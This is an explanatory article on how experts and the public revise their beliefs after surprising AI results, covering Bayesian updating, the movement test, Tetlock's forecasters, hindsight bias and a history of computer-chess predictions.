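# How the public and experts revise their beliefs after AI surprises

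## What it means to revise a belief well

Belief revision is a change in what people think, or how sure they are of it, in response to new evidence. Psychologists, economists and forecasters study it mostly with probability theory, because anyone can compare a belief stated as a probability with what later happened. Artificial intelligence (AI) provides awkward test cases because machines have done some things decades later than their builders promised and others years before most specialists thought possible. After each result, specialists and the public had to decide how much else to rethink.

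In early 2022 two AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, estimated the probability that by 2025 an AI would be able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for the best secondary-school mathematicians. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, gave 8% and recorded Yudkowsky's figure as 16%. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had reached gold-medal level. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quoted the conditions: the model followed the human contestants' rules, worked in two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language.

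Someone who shared Christiano's 8% might also have given a 25% chance to transformative AI by 2040, meaning AI powerful enough to remake the economy. After the medal, this person might move to 40%, roughly the change Christiano had said in advance he would make. If 40% is about right, moving only to 26% is underreaction and jumping to 95% is overreaction. The person might instead decide that olympiad problems only ever needed drilled technique, so the medal has no bearing on the forecast, and stay at 25%. Psychologists call this rationalization, which means reinterpreting a failed expectation so that the belief behind it need not change. A common form in this field is the AI effect, the tendency to stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. The explanation about drilled technique may be correct, but the person did not hold it before the medal.

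### The probability given beforehand

A capability surprise is an AI achievement that a person or group had thought unlikely to happen by the date it did. The probability they gave it is a better measure of surprise than their astonishment, because people are often astonished by things they had predicted. Whether an achievement counts as a surprise also depends on who made the forecast, what they forecast, and when. Christiano gave a bronze or silver medal a probability of perhaps 20%, well above his probability for gold, and wrote that he would draw none of the conclusions from it that he would draw from gold.

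The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 shows how much the date and the wording matter. The hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture closely tied to the prime numbers, is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers prizes for solving. In 2025 the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asked over 330 experts and 60 superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments) how likely AI was to solve one of these problems, or substantially assist in solving one, by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* reports a median answer of 20.4% among experts and 20.5% among superforecasters. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) is a stricter question, since it requires an AI working independently and a proof in a peer-reviewed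 journal. The median date among its 17 forecasters was December 2035.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, published a proof he made with the company's model Claude. According to Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026), the proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a proof-checking language. Three days later, The Innovation Insights published *AI-assisted proof of Riemann Hypothesis passes independent verification* (2026).

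The LEAP panel's 20% probably understates what its members thought a machine could do, because it was partly a forecast of when the Clay Institute would recognize a solution. The LEAP question counts a problem as solved only when the institute says so, and the institute requires publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance among mathematicians. Dan Mayland, the superforecaster whom the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed, put 2% on 2027 almost entirely because of the two-year wait, and 40% on 2030. In October 2026 an AI had already proved a weaker relative of the hypothesis, the subject of Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). A reader of that article had good reason to be less surprised in November than someone still relying on a forecast from 2025.

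### Bayes' rule, in odds

Bayes' rule fixes the right size of an update. It is easiest to use with odds, the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false, so that a probability of 25% becomes odds of 1 to 3. The rule is then a single multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Christiano's planned move from 25% to 40% takes the odds from 1:3 to 2:3, which means a likelihood ratio of 2. Together with his 8% for the medal, that pins down the rest of what he must have thought. An AI gold by 2025 had a chance of 12.8% if transformative AI was coming by 2040, and of 6.4% if it was not. (A quarter of 12.8 plus three quarters of 6.4 makes 8.)

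The one-in-twelve event only doubled the odds because the strength of evidence depends on how much more likely it is if the claim is true than if it is false. Evidence that is equally unlikely in both cases should not change anyone's belief. Rarity does limit how much a belief can rise. An event to which someone gave 8% can multiply the probability that person gives to another claim by at most 12.5, and an event to which someone gave 80% can multiply it by at most 1.25. People who say they expected a result therefore cannot also say that it made them many times more confident in another claim, though it could have made them much less confident.

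The same arithmetic can be used to compare forecasters. An observer who trusted Yudkowsky and Christiano equally in 2022 might favor Yudkowsky 2 to 1 after an AI won gold, because his view made that outcome twice as probable. If no AI had won gold, the observer would have favored Christiano 92 to 84, or about 1.1 to 1. Christiano first wrote up the bet this way. A commenter objected that 2 to 1 was far too strong, since neither man had spent much effort on the olympiad question, and Christiano agreed that it was unreasonable as a prescription. The objection seems right, because a quick forecast only loosely reflects someone's whole view of AI, so its success is weaker evidence for that view.

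### One surprise, several beliefs

The same news can properly overturn one belief and barely change a related one, because each claim has its own likelihood ratio. Suppose that a program beats the world champion at a board game, and that a forecaster had given this a 20% chance. She had also given a 20% chance to the claim that fast search through positions is enough for championship play. If the win was 60% likely under that claim and 10% likely otherwise, the likelihood ratio is 6, and her probability for the claim should rise to 60%. She had given a 5% chance to the claim that machines will do every job as well as people within twenty years. The win was perhaps 24% likely if that claim is true and just under 20% likely if it is false, so the ratio is about 1.2, and her 5% should rise to about 6%. Both revisions are correct, though someone who saw only the second might think she had ignored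 the evidence.

Christiano listed in advance how an AI winning gold at the math olympiad would change his beliefs. It would raise his estimate of the chance of a hard takeoff, a very abrupt jump in AI ability, from 30% to 50%. It would tell him little about what he called deep facts about intelligence, because he and Yudkowsky were both hopeful about similar methods for proving theorems. It also wouldn't settle whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, since theorem proving had never been one.

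How a machine achieves a result also affects how much a belief should change. One commenter on the bet, a former olympiad medallist, noted that in a lucky year such as 2015 a dedicated program could score 35 out of 42 points while being nowhere near able to solve the hardest problem. A gold won that way would be weak evidence about general ability. The 2025 result was stronger evidence because, according to the OpenAI researcher's announcement, which Willison quoted, the model had not relied on a narrow method built for the task. Romero wrote that the Riemann proof "changes everything". Perhaps it does, but the proof is stronger evidence for some beliefs than for others, and without a named belief and a number nobody can tell whether such a reaction is too large.

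### Why the next update should average zero

If a forecaster expects next year's evidence to raise her estimate on average, she already has a reason to raise it today. A rational estimate therefore equals the average of the estimates she might hold later, each weighted by its probability. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale.

The direction of the next update can be predictable, though people often assume otherwise, as long as the expected change is zero. Carlsmith (2023) shows this in *Predictable updating about AI risk*. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election, and is about to open the newspaper, is also 99% sure of becoming more confident. The 1% chance of a 99-point fall balances the probable rise of one point. Christiano's expected change in 2022 was also about zero. He gave a 92% chance to there being no gold medal, which would lower his probability of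 transformative AI from 25% to about 23.7%, and an 8% chance to a gold medal, which would raise it to 40%.

A person should think the chance that a belief will ever grow to x times its present size is at most 1 in x. Someone at 1%, for example, should think it no more than 10% likely that he will ever reach 10%. Carlsmith used similar reasoning to find a mistake in his own estimates. In an earlier report he had put the risk of existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that relevantly advanced systems would exist by then at 65%. Together these implied that, if he saw such systems arrive, he would be about 92% confident of avoiding catastrophe. He expected to be much less confident than that, so he concluded that the 5% was too low.

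### The movement test

To judge an update directly one must know how strong the evidence was, and with AI results people rarely agree about that. Two economists found a way round the problem. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, start from the idea that someone who changes her mind a lot should, on average, be learning a lot. They define two quantities for a belief p in a yes-or-no claim:

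- movement: the sum of the squared changes in p from each date to the next;
- uncertainty: p(1 − p), which is largest, at 0.25, when p is one half, and zero when the person is certain.

For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty, whatever the evidence and over any period. Over a single step from p to q, movement minus the fall in uncertainty equals (2p − 1)(p − q). The first factor is known before the step, and the second averages zero because of the martingale property, so the product also averages zero.

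Suppose a forecaster gives a 0.20 chance that AI will meet some target by the end of next year, and a new model is due. There is a 0.3 chance that the model does well and her estimate rises to 0.50, and a 0.7 chance that it disappoints and her estimate falls to 0.0714. The probability-weighted average of the two estimates is 0.20, which matches her current estimate, as it should. Her initial uncertainty, measured as variance, is 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16.

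| New belief | Chance | Movement | Uncertainty afterwards | Fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.3 | 0.0900 | 0.2500 | −0.0900 |
| 0.0714 | 0.7 | 0.0165 | 0.0663 | 0.0937 |
| Weighted average | | 0.0386 | 0.1214 | 0.0386 |

*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) describes the equality between movement in beliefs and the fall in uncertainty as giving the "correct" amount of volatility in beliefs. Movement well above the fall in uncertainty suggests overreaction, or forgetting what one knew before, while movement well below it suggests underreaction, or clinging to a first impression.

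The equality holds on average over everything that might have happened, but a real forecaster lives through only one version, so in practice one person's record on one question almost never shows that they revised their beliefs irrationally. In the first row of the table, the forecaster moved by 0.09 while her uncertainty went up, which looks flighty, yet she did exactly what Bayes' rule requires. Augenblick and Rabin calculate how much movement a single series of beliefs must contain before it counts as evidence of irrationality. For a belief that starts at one half and ends in certainty, a rational person's movement exceeds 5 at most 5% of the time. A tighter proof lowers the threshold to 2.69, and they suspect that the true figure is about 1.31. A swing from 10% to 90% adds 0.64, so even the lowest of these thresholds takes more than two such swings. There is no threshold for too little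 movement. If a single gaffe would lose a politician the race and he never makes one, his odds improve slightly each day, and an observer who follows along in tiny steps is perfectly rational.

Many series of forecasts, taken together, can show whether people move their beliefs too much. Augenblick and Rabin's test compares how much forecasts move with how much uncertainty falls. Across more than three thousand forecasters and nearly 300 geopolitical events, they found 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty warranted. Careless reporting also adds movement, and *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), which used the test on AI agents, warns that such noise can make a rational agent seem to overreact. Noise probably doesn't explain the 20%, because in Augenblick and Rabin's simulation, people whose true belief was 50% would have to scatter their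 answers over a range of nearly 50 points to produce that much extra movement.

The test can catch people whose beliefs swing too much, but it will often miss people who ignore evidence, a limitation that matters a good deal for AI. Someone who ignores a piece of evidence can pass because their series of beliefs is the same as the one a rational person would produce if that evidence had never arrived.

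### Why timelines slip when nothing happens

The movement test needs probabilities, but much of the debate about AI is in years. A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, usually given as the median, the year by which the forecaster thinks AI is as likely as not to have reached it. The test relies on probabilities having a fixed scale from 0 to 1, which years lack. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any series of expected values, no matter how much it jumps around, could be the likely path of a rational person's expectations for some range of outcomes. Timelines also tend to shift even when forecasters haven't changed their minds.

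Suppose a forecaster thinks an event has a 2% chance of happening in any given year, and never changes that estimate. The chance that it hasn't happened after n years is 0.98 to the power n, which falls to about one half after 34 years, so in 2026 her median forecast is 2060. If the event hasn't happened by 2027, her median is still 34 years away, so it moves to 2061. It moves one year later with each year that passes without the event, although she has learned nothing about the yearly chance. Her probability that the event happens by a fixed date also falls. For 2060, it falls from about 50% in 2026 to about 38% in 2036. This is consistent with the martingale property, because each year there was a small chance that the event would happen and raise her probability to 100%.

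Her median date slips faster if she is unsure of the yearly chance, because each year without success then gives her reason to lower it. Laplace's rule of succession, the classical treatment, starts from complete ignorance and sets the chance of success after n failures at 1 in n + 2. Each year without success also lengthens the median wait by a year under this rule, so the median date moves two years later for every year that passes. In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson found severe problems with applying the rule to artificial general intelligence (AGI) and built a more flexible family of rules. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains that one setting in this family is the chance of success in the first year of research, and another controls how quickly failures lower the estimate.

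A timeline that has slipped by a few years is not by itself a sign of error, and the first step in judging the change is to subtract the elapsed time. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since* reports that one contributor moved his median for AGI from 2033 to 2035 between July and November 2025. If he had assumed a constant yearly chance of AGI, his median would have moved four months later simply because four months had passed without it. The rest was a real revision, which he attributed to early results from a new forecasting model.

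### What surveys can and cannot pick up

All of this concerns individuals, but most of the evidence about AI beliefs comes from surveys of groups. Panel surveys follow the same people over time, while repeated cross-sections put the same question to a new sample each time. The UK Data Service's *Analysing change over time* describes both designs. If half of a group goes from 10% to 30% and the other half goes from 30% to 10%, the average stays at 20%, and a repeated cross-section would show no change. The average can also rise without anyone changing their mind, as when a research field takes in many newcomers who already expect fast progress.

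Identifying who changed their beliefs and running the movement test both require a panel, such as LEAP. In 2026 LEAP's organisers repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about AI's impact on society by 2040, and published the new answers in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. However, panels are expensive and people drop out of them. If the members who leave have lost interest in AI, those who remain will look more engaged than the population they came from. Repeated cross-sections avoid that problem and are better for following a whole population over many years, so much of the polling on AI uses them.

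The wording of the question matters as much as the choice of sample. A belief about capability, such as whether AI will prove a given theorem by 2030, is a probability about something that events will eventually settle. Concern combines probabilities with what people value and how vivid the prospect feels. Carlsmith describes expecting language models to improve quickly, then trying a new one and feeling his gut catch up with his head. A pollster who questioned him before and after would have found little change in his beliefs about capability but a large change in how worried he was. He regards the change in worry as mostly a mistake, since he already had the relevant information.

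Policy preferences are tied even less directly to beliefs about what AI can do, because they also depend on what a law would cost and whether people trust the officials who would enforce it. Behaviour depends on money, habit and what software an employer has installed. Someone who learns that AI now proves famous theorems can completely revise her view of its abilities and, without being inconsistent, feel no more worried than before, oppose new regulation and keep using a chatbot for recipes. If a poll finds that worry about AI stayed flat after a striking result, respondents may have failed to revise their beliefs, or they may have revised their beliefs about capability and not thought the news was bad.

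## How people commonly err when evidence surprises them

In the 1960s psychologists began to measure how far people depart from Bayes' rule, using bags of coloured poker chips. One bag holds 70% red chips and 30% blue, and the other holds the reverse. The experimenter picks a bag at random and draws twelve chips, returning each one before drawing the next, and gets eight red and four blue. The participant then estimates the probability that the bag is the mostly red one.

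Each red chip has a likelihood ratio of 7/3 in favour of the mostly red bag, and each blue chip has a ratio of 3/7, so the four blue chips cancel four of the red ones. The remaining four red chips give (7/3)⁴, or about 29.6. Since the odds began at 1 to 1, the right answer is about 97%. The psychologist Ward Edwards reports in *Conservatism in human information processing* (written in 1968 and republished online in 2013) that most people answer between 70% and 80%. A single red chip already justifies 70%, so someone who answers 70% after seeing all twelve chips has revised their belief only as much as Bayes' rule allows after one red chip.

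Edwards called this error conservatism. He found that people's opinions change in an orderly way, usually in proportion to what Bayes' rule requires, so people seem to discount evidence rather than ignore it. In *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, Phillips and Edwards (1966) tested in three experiments what makes the error larger or smaller. Neither the starting probability nor the number of chips participants saw affected how conservative they were, but they were less conservative when each chip was weaker evidence.

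Individuals vary a good deal around this average. *Base rate neglect and conservatism in probabilistic reasoning* (2022) reports a study in which participants judged how likely each possible probability was, instead of giving a single figure. Most gave too little weight to the base rate, the probability they should have started from, though they did better when the experimenters stated it outright. Many were also conservative, meaning they gave too little weight to new evidence, but the two errors were not clearly related within individuals. The errors have opposite effects, since neglecting the base rate makes the latest evidence count for too much.

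### Weak signals and strong ones

Most later experiments also found underreaction, but economists studying the stock market found that prices swing more than the news seems to justify. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* offers a way to reconcile these findings. According to the paper, a 2019 survey of the field covered more than 500 experimental conditions in 21 papers, and none used a signal weaker than a draw from a 60/40 bag. Psychologists had therefore based their conclusion that people underreact almost entirely on tests with strong evidence.

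The new experiment gave 500 people signals of 16 different strengths, starting from even odds each time. When a signal should have moved them to 67% or more, they moved too little. When it should have moved them to somewhere below 60%, they moved too far, and they treated the weakest signals as if they were about twice as strong as they were. The economists fitted a formula to the answers:

perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76

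Strength here is the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio. The formula gives these typical answers:

| Correct answer | Typical answer |
|---|---|
| 51% | 51.9% |
| 55% | 56.5% |
| 64% | 64% |
| 80% | 76% |
| 90% | 83% |

People may overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones because they have only a rough sense of how strong a signal is. They therefore guess towards the middle of the range, much as they do when judging weights or the brightness of lights. If this explanation is right, people with the roughest sense should make both errors most. In the experiment, both errors were larger among people whose answers varied more, people who scored lower on a test of reflective thinking, and people new to the task.

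The pattern also appears where mistakes cost more. The economists applied the movement test to bets on more than 20,000 sporting events and to over 4 million daily prices of stock-index options. Months before an option expired, when a day's news reveals little about the final price, beliefs moved more than uncertainty fell. In the last two weeks, when news is more informative, beliefs moved by about the right amount or too little. Option prices also reflect how much risk traders will accept, so they measure belief imperfectly, but the sports bets showed the same broad pattern.

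Someone who follows AI sees weak evidence most weeks, such as a product demonstration or a small benchmark gain, and strong evidence only occasionally. If each demonstration alone should move a person from 50% to 51%, ten together should move them to about 60%. Someone who misread each one as the formula predicts would reach 68%, but would move only to 83% after a single result that justifies 90%. The true figure for the ten demonstrations is probably lower than 68%, because participants in the experiment also gave too little weight to the number of signals they received. Still, the same person can easily overreact to weekly news and underreact to a landmark result. These findings are hard to apply to real AI results because the experimenters knew how strong each signal was, and nobody knows how strong a signal a gold medal in mathematics is.

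### Political experts and their failed forecasts

One solution is to make people say in advance how strong the evidence will be. The psychologist Philip Tetlock did this in a study of political experts that ran for almost 20 years and became a book in 2005, which Collins reviews in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. The experts typically had a doctorate and averaged twelve years of experience. For each question, they divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position. Their forecasts were barely better than giving every outcome an equal chance.

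To measure belief revision, Tetlock also needed to know how confident the experts were in their view of a situation, and how likely they thought an outcome was if that view was right and if it was wrong. These figures determine how much an expert should update. Suppose an expert is 80% sure that progress in language models is about to stall. She gives an AI a 10% chance of winning olympiad gold by 2025 if she is right, and a 60% chance if she is wrong. After an AI wins gold, her odds of being right should fall by a factor of six, from 4:1 to 2:3, which lowers her confidence from 80% to 40%.

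Tetlock's experts revised their beliefs less than their own probability estimates required. He divided them into foxes, who draw on many small and sometimes conflicting ideas, and hedgehogs, who apply one big idea to everything. When a result surprised them, foxes moved about 59% of the required amount and hedgehogs 19%. In the example, a typical fox would end at 56% and a typical hedgehog at 72%. In some exercises the hedgehogs moved in the wrong direction. Part of the trouble was that experts asked how likely an outcome was if they were right, but few considered without prompting how likely it was if they were wrong, which is the other half of the likelihood ratio.

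Open-mindedness also led experts into error. Tetlock asked some experts to split a question, such as whether Canada would break up, into many detailed scenarios and give each a probability. The probabilities should have added up to 1, but the total averaged 1.58 overall and 2.09 among foxes, the more open-minded experts. When foxes adjusted their figures to add up to 1, their forecasts were no better than those of hedgehogs. This is a reason for caution about AI scenarios, because a reader who finds each one plausible can easily give the whole set too much probability. According to the Long Now Foundation (2015), Tetlock described good forecasters as people who learned to steer between "This changes everything" and "This is just a blip".

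Many experts defended their failed forecasts. CXO Advisory, an investment research site, lists bad timing, close calls and bad luck among the defences in Tetlock's book. Anyone who has made a wrong forecast about AI could use similar defences.

People who use the defence from timing accept that the event they predicted has not happened, but say it is still coming. A commenter on *Predictable updating about AI risk* recalled an argument from around 2018 to 2021, based on an estimate that the computation used to train the largest models was doubling every 3.4 months. At that rate, a training run would cost about $1 trillion by 2025, so the trend would have to end, and an AI winter (a collapse of funding and interest) would follow unless AGI came first. Someone who made this argument could say that the winter is merely late, but they would be overlooking their mistake about the growth rate,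 since computation had been doubling only every six to ten months or so.

A forecaster who was wrong can also claim to have been almost right. OpenAI's model scored 35 points out of 42 at the 2025 olympiad, exactly the mark needed for gold, so anyone who had bet against it could say that one point fewer would have proved them right. Collins notes that Tetlock's experts often defended their own errors as near misses, but almost none of them excused a rival whose predicted event had nearly happened. An honest forecaster who calls the sceptic's error small because of one point would also accept that the optimist's success was small.

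Other people see the result and then decide that the test was irrelevant. A sceptic might have said that proving the Riemann hypothesis would take real mathematical insight, and might now say that a proof of 17 million lines took only patience. The AI effect often takes this form. The objection could be sound, but the sceptic should be able to say what sort of proof would have counted.

Tetlock's experts also defended their wrong forecasts as the right mistake to make, because it is better to be safe than sorry. People who predict AI disasters that do not happen can say the same. This defence may justify a precaution, but it does not make the forecast accurate. Tetlock adjusted his scoring in several ways to allow for such defences, and the hedgehogs still did worse than the foxes.

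People may have so many ways to defend their beliefs that a surprise leaves nobody feeling wrong. In *Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock*, Tetlock recalls that American liberals expected President Reagan's policies to push the Soviet Union back towards Stalinism, while conservatives expected it to stay as it was. Neither side foresaw Gorbachev's reforms, yet afterwards almost everyone felt events had somehow proved them right. Conservatives, for instance, said they had driven the Soviets to change.

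### How hindsight hides a surprise

People also sometimes misremember their forecasts once they know what happened. Many of Tetlock's experts claimed to have given higher probabilities to the actual outcomes than they had, though foxes did this less often than hedgehogs. Psychologists call this hindsight bias, and Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth demonstrated it in *I knew it would happen* (1975). Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, they asked Israeli students how likely various outcomes were, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Between two weeks and several months later, they asked the same students to recall their answers as accurately as they could, and to say which events they thought had happened. The students tended to overstate the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened, and to understate those they had given to events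 they believed had not.

The Center for the Study of Intelligence, the CIA's in-house research centre, suggests that people absorb new information into what they already know so quickly that they are largely unaware their view has changed. When they try to recall the old view, they may start from the new one.

This false memory can also prevent an update, because an event that seemed likely beforehand cannot raise other beliefs by much. If a forecaster gave an event 8%, its occurrence can multiply her probability for another claim by at most 12.5. If she now remembers saying 30%, that limit falls to about 3.3, so she may update too little even if her reasoning is faultless. Because of this false memory, polls taken after an AI result will tend to understate how much it surprised people. Christiano's 8% for olympiad gold is useful evidence mainly because he wrote it down in 2022, before he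 could know the result.

### Carlsmith's argument about predictable worry

Carlsmith's essay describes a mistake people make before the evidence arrives. He had noticed that many people, including himself, became more worried about AI whenever a better model came out, even if they had expected better models. He starts from the martingale property, which says that a person's current estimate should equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later. He adds that anyone can predict that AI will improve a great deal, so people who expect to think the risk is higher once they see those systems should raise their estimates now.

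His worked example, from 2023, concerned GPT-6, then a hypothetical model. Suppose a woman is 80% sure that it will be "scary smart". If it is, she will put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Her estimate today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. But because she hasn't seen such a model, she imagines that a scary one would lead her to estimate only 20%, and she arrives at 18%. The inconsistency could cost her money. Suppose a ticket pays $100 in a catastrophe. She would agree now to sell it for $30 if the model is scary, because she thinks it would then be worth $20 to her. When the scary model arrives, she values the ticket at $50.

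Carlsmith thinks people's gut beliefs lag behind their stated beliefs because the future is hard to picture. A recruit may sincerely say he expects the trenches to be terrible and some of his friends to die, and still be unprepared for either. In April 2023, Carlsmith read a paper about 25 AI characters living in a simulated town and felt more inclined to think he was living in a simulation himself. Yet a friend had told him months earlier that such things were coming, and he had not doubted it. Seeing an event happen can also make it feel less alarming. He suggests that an AI winning the math olympiad might feel harmless when it came, because it would happen in the ordinary world, alongside everyday things like his back pain.

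By the same reasoning, people who call the risk negligible should think it very unlikely that evidence will ever raise their estimate much. The philosopher David Thorstad had put the chance of catastrophe at 0.00002%. Anyone who holds that estimate should see at most a 0.01% chance that evidence will ever raise it to 0.2%. If they already expect a very impressive model and think that seeing one might raise their estimate to 1%, their present estimate is too low. Thorstad had come to think even his number was too high, and he doubted that estimating AI risk makes sense at all.

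Carlsmith himself objects that closeness can distort judgment. A man who is afraid of flying, for example, should not raise his estimate of a crash today because he knows he will panic on board. Carlsmith trusts his future self on AI because that self will have more data, but he calls this a judgment call. The experiments on weak signals give some reason to trust the earlier estimate when the new evidence is only a vivid demonstration. Carlsmith also warns against taking tiny probabilities literally. Someone pressed for the chance that the next president will be a potato might say one in 10⁵⁰ and later one in 10⁴⁰, without having learned anything or made a serious mistake.

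Rising worry can also be rational, within limits. In an example that Carlsmith credits to the researcher Katja Grace, a boater thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead and a 10% chance that any waterfall would be big enough to kill him, so his risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile ahead will say so. He will probably see no sign, and his estimate will then rise to 10%. Someone who thinks advanced AI is probably coming and probably safe is in a similar position. But if the boater jumps to 50% when he sees no sign, either he has learned something else or he did not believe his earlier figures.

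Commenters on the essay disputed Carlsmith's suggestion that evidence usually moves people towards the truth, arguing that half the steps of a random walk lead away from where it ends. The commenter who recalled the trillion-dollar argument added that the public evidence on scaling had seemed compatible with slow progress at the time. If so, some of the alarm in 2023 was a reasonable response to new information. Neither point undermines the essay's main argument, because it applies only to people who say they expected what they saw.

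### When resisting the evidence is reasonable

A person who barely moves after a striking result may doubt the report. Suppose a company announces that its model has passed a test. The model had a 60% chance of passing if a claim about AI is true and a 3% chance if it is false, a likelihood ratio of 20. Someone who gave the claim a 10% chance beforehand and trusts the company completely should move to 69%. Someone who also started at 10% but thinks the company would announce a pass after one in five failures should use a ratio of only about 3 and move to 25%. Both have followed Bayes' rule, though the second person looks stubborn to the first.

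People can also start with the same probability but hold it more or less firmly. Two mathematicians might each give AI a one-in-three chance of solving the next famous problem it tries, one because she thinks AI can solve either nearly all such problems or hardly any, and the other because he thinks it can solve about a third of them. After a single success, the first might reasonably move to 71% for the next problem and the second to 43%. (These figures assume starting distributions of Beta(0.25, 0.5) and Beta(2, 4).) *Base rate neglect and conservatism in probabilistic reasoning* collected people's full distributions because a single figure cannot show this difference.

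These explanations have limits. Doubt about a source can move the likelihood ratio towards 1, but it cannot turn a reported success into evidence against AI's abilities unless the source is more likely to report a success when there was none than when there was one. Doubt also does not easily excuse Tetlock's experts, because their own estimates determined how much they should have updated. Experts might reasonably revise those estimates after learning that an outcome came about in a way nobody had considered, but if this were the usual explanation, they should have updated too much about as often as too little.

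To tell reasonable doubt from stubbornness, a researcher would need to question the same people before a result, after its announcement, and again after an independent check. The first round would ask how likely a success is if their view is right and if it is wrong, how firmly they hold that view, how much they trust the source, and what they would conclude from a failure. If a failure would make them more confident in their view, a success has to make them less so. In the company example, the doubter should go from 25% to 69% when the check confirms the pass. With the Riemann proof, anyone who withheld belief on 20 November 2026 only because an Anthropic employee had published it should have become more confident three days later, when the independent verification was reported.

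An experiment could add a comparison by randomly telling participants that either a company or an outside laboratory reported the result. Half of each group would read about a success and half about a failure. People who distrust companies for good reason might discount a company's successes but believe it when it admits a failure, because it has little motive to invent one. The outside laboratory has no motive to favor either result, so participants who also dismiss its successes but accept its failures are probably protecting a belief.

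## Chess, 1957 to 1997: was the test moved after the machine passed it?

Nobody ran an experiment like that on computer chess, but several people said what they expected of chess machines long before one beat the world champion in 1997. Their statements help us judge the common charge that AI's sceptics move the goalposts whenever a machine succeeds (the "AI effect").

### Forty years of forecasts

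In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it, and that a computer would prove an important new theorem. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) gives their reasons: computers could already design small electric motors, play a fair game of checkers and compose music, and research was moving fast. A chess player recalls in Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon* that he laughed at the forecast because he thought he knew too much about chess to believe it.

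Simon's prediction about chess took forty years to come true, rather than the ten he expected. In 1996 he admitted one mistake to the New York Times, whose report also ran in The Spokesman-Review as *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*. He had not understood that computers would draw level with people through brute force, the checking of enormous numbers of positions. Two years later, in Rapaport and Simon's email exchange *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (1998), he called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons. Tetlock's experts used the same defence, that only the timing was wrong. But the delay was evidence about how fast such research goes, and Simon's reply did not take it into account.

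The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus erred in the other direction. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Blues for Deep Blue*, he claimed in *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992), a new edition of a 1972 book, that formidable chess machines would always remain science fiction. If that summary is fair, the claim was already out of date in 1992, since computers had been beating grandmasters for several years.

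In August 1968 John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", lost a friendly game to the Scottish champion David Levy at a party in Edinburgh and predicted that a program would beat him within ten years. Levy, who earned £895 a year, offered to bet £500 that none would. McCarthy accepted and shared the stake with their host, Donald Michie. Levy recalls in Newborn's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006) that the bets eventually came to £1,250 against four researchers. A bet at even odds shows only that Levy thought the chance of a program beating him was below one half and the researchers thought it was above, though Levy says he was certain he would win.

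Levy won his bet in 1978 by beating the program Chess 4.7 by 3½ to 1½, mostly with quiet moves whose purpose lay further ahead than the program could search. Yet the match made him less confident about the future. In 1973 he had written that an electronic world champion belonged in science fiction. Now he wrote that his opponent was far stronger than he had thought possible in 1968, and that hardly anything would surprise him. He won one more bet, which ran for five years, and then refused to make others. In 1989 he played Deep Thought, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, and correctly predicted that he would lose 4–0. Levy revised his beliefs well because he paid attention to the strength of the losing program, which was better evidence than the result of the bet.

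When McCarthy paid the bet, he wrote to Levy that he didn't mind losing, because he had expected an intelligent program to win and was sorry that the real progress had all come from brute force. His forecast was still wrong, since the brute-force programs were the strongest available and they lost too. But if Levy remembers the letter correctly, a leading AI researcher had already distinguished playing chess well from playing it intelligently 19 years before a machine beat the champion.

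By the late 1980s forecasts were going wrong in both directions. At a 1984 conference, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*, a panel of experts could not agree whether a computer would ever beat the best human player. In January 1988 reporters asked Garry Kasparov, the world champion, whether a computer would beat any grandmaster before 2000. He answered "No way", but ten months later Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen, according to a Scientific American article by the program's creators (1990). In Compute!'s *Deep Thought* (1990), a computing specialist predicted a machine champion within four years, which was three years too early. People who followed computer chess closely therefore had little reason to be surprised when a computer beat Kasparov. *ComputerChess History*, written before that win, suggested he might hold out for a few more years but called the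 outcome inevitable.

In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had made a different kind of forecast, about what championship chess requires. He predicted that no program built only for chess would ever beat everyone. He expected a program that could do so to have general intelligence, and said it might turn down a game by saying "No, I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry." A narrow chess program that beat everyone would refute this forecast in any year.

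### How Deep Blue chose its moves

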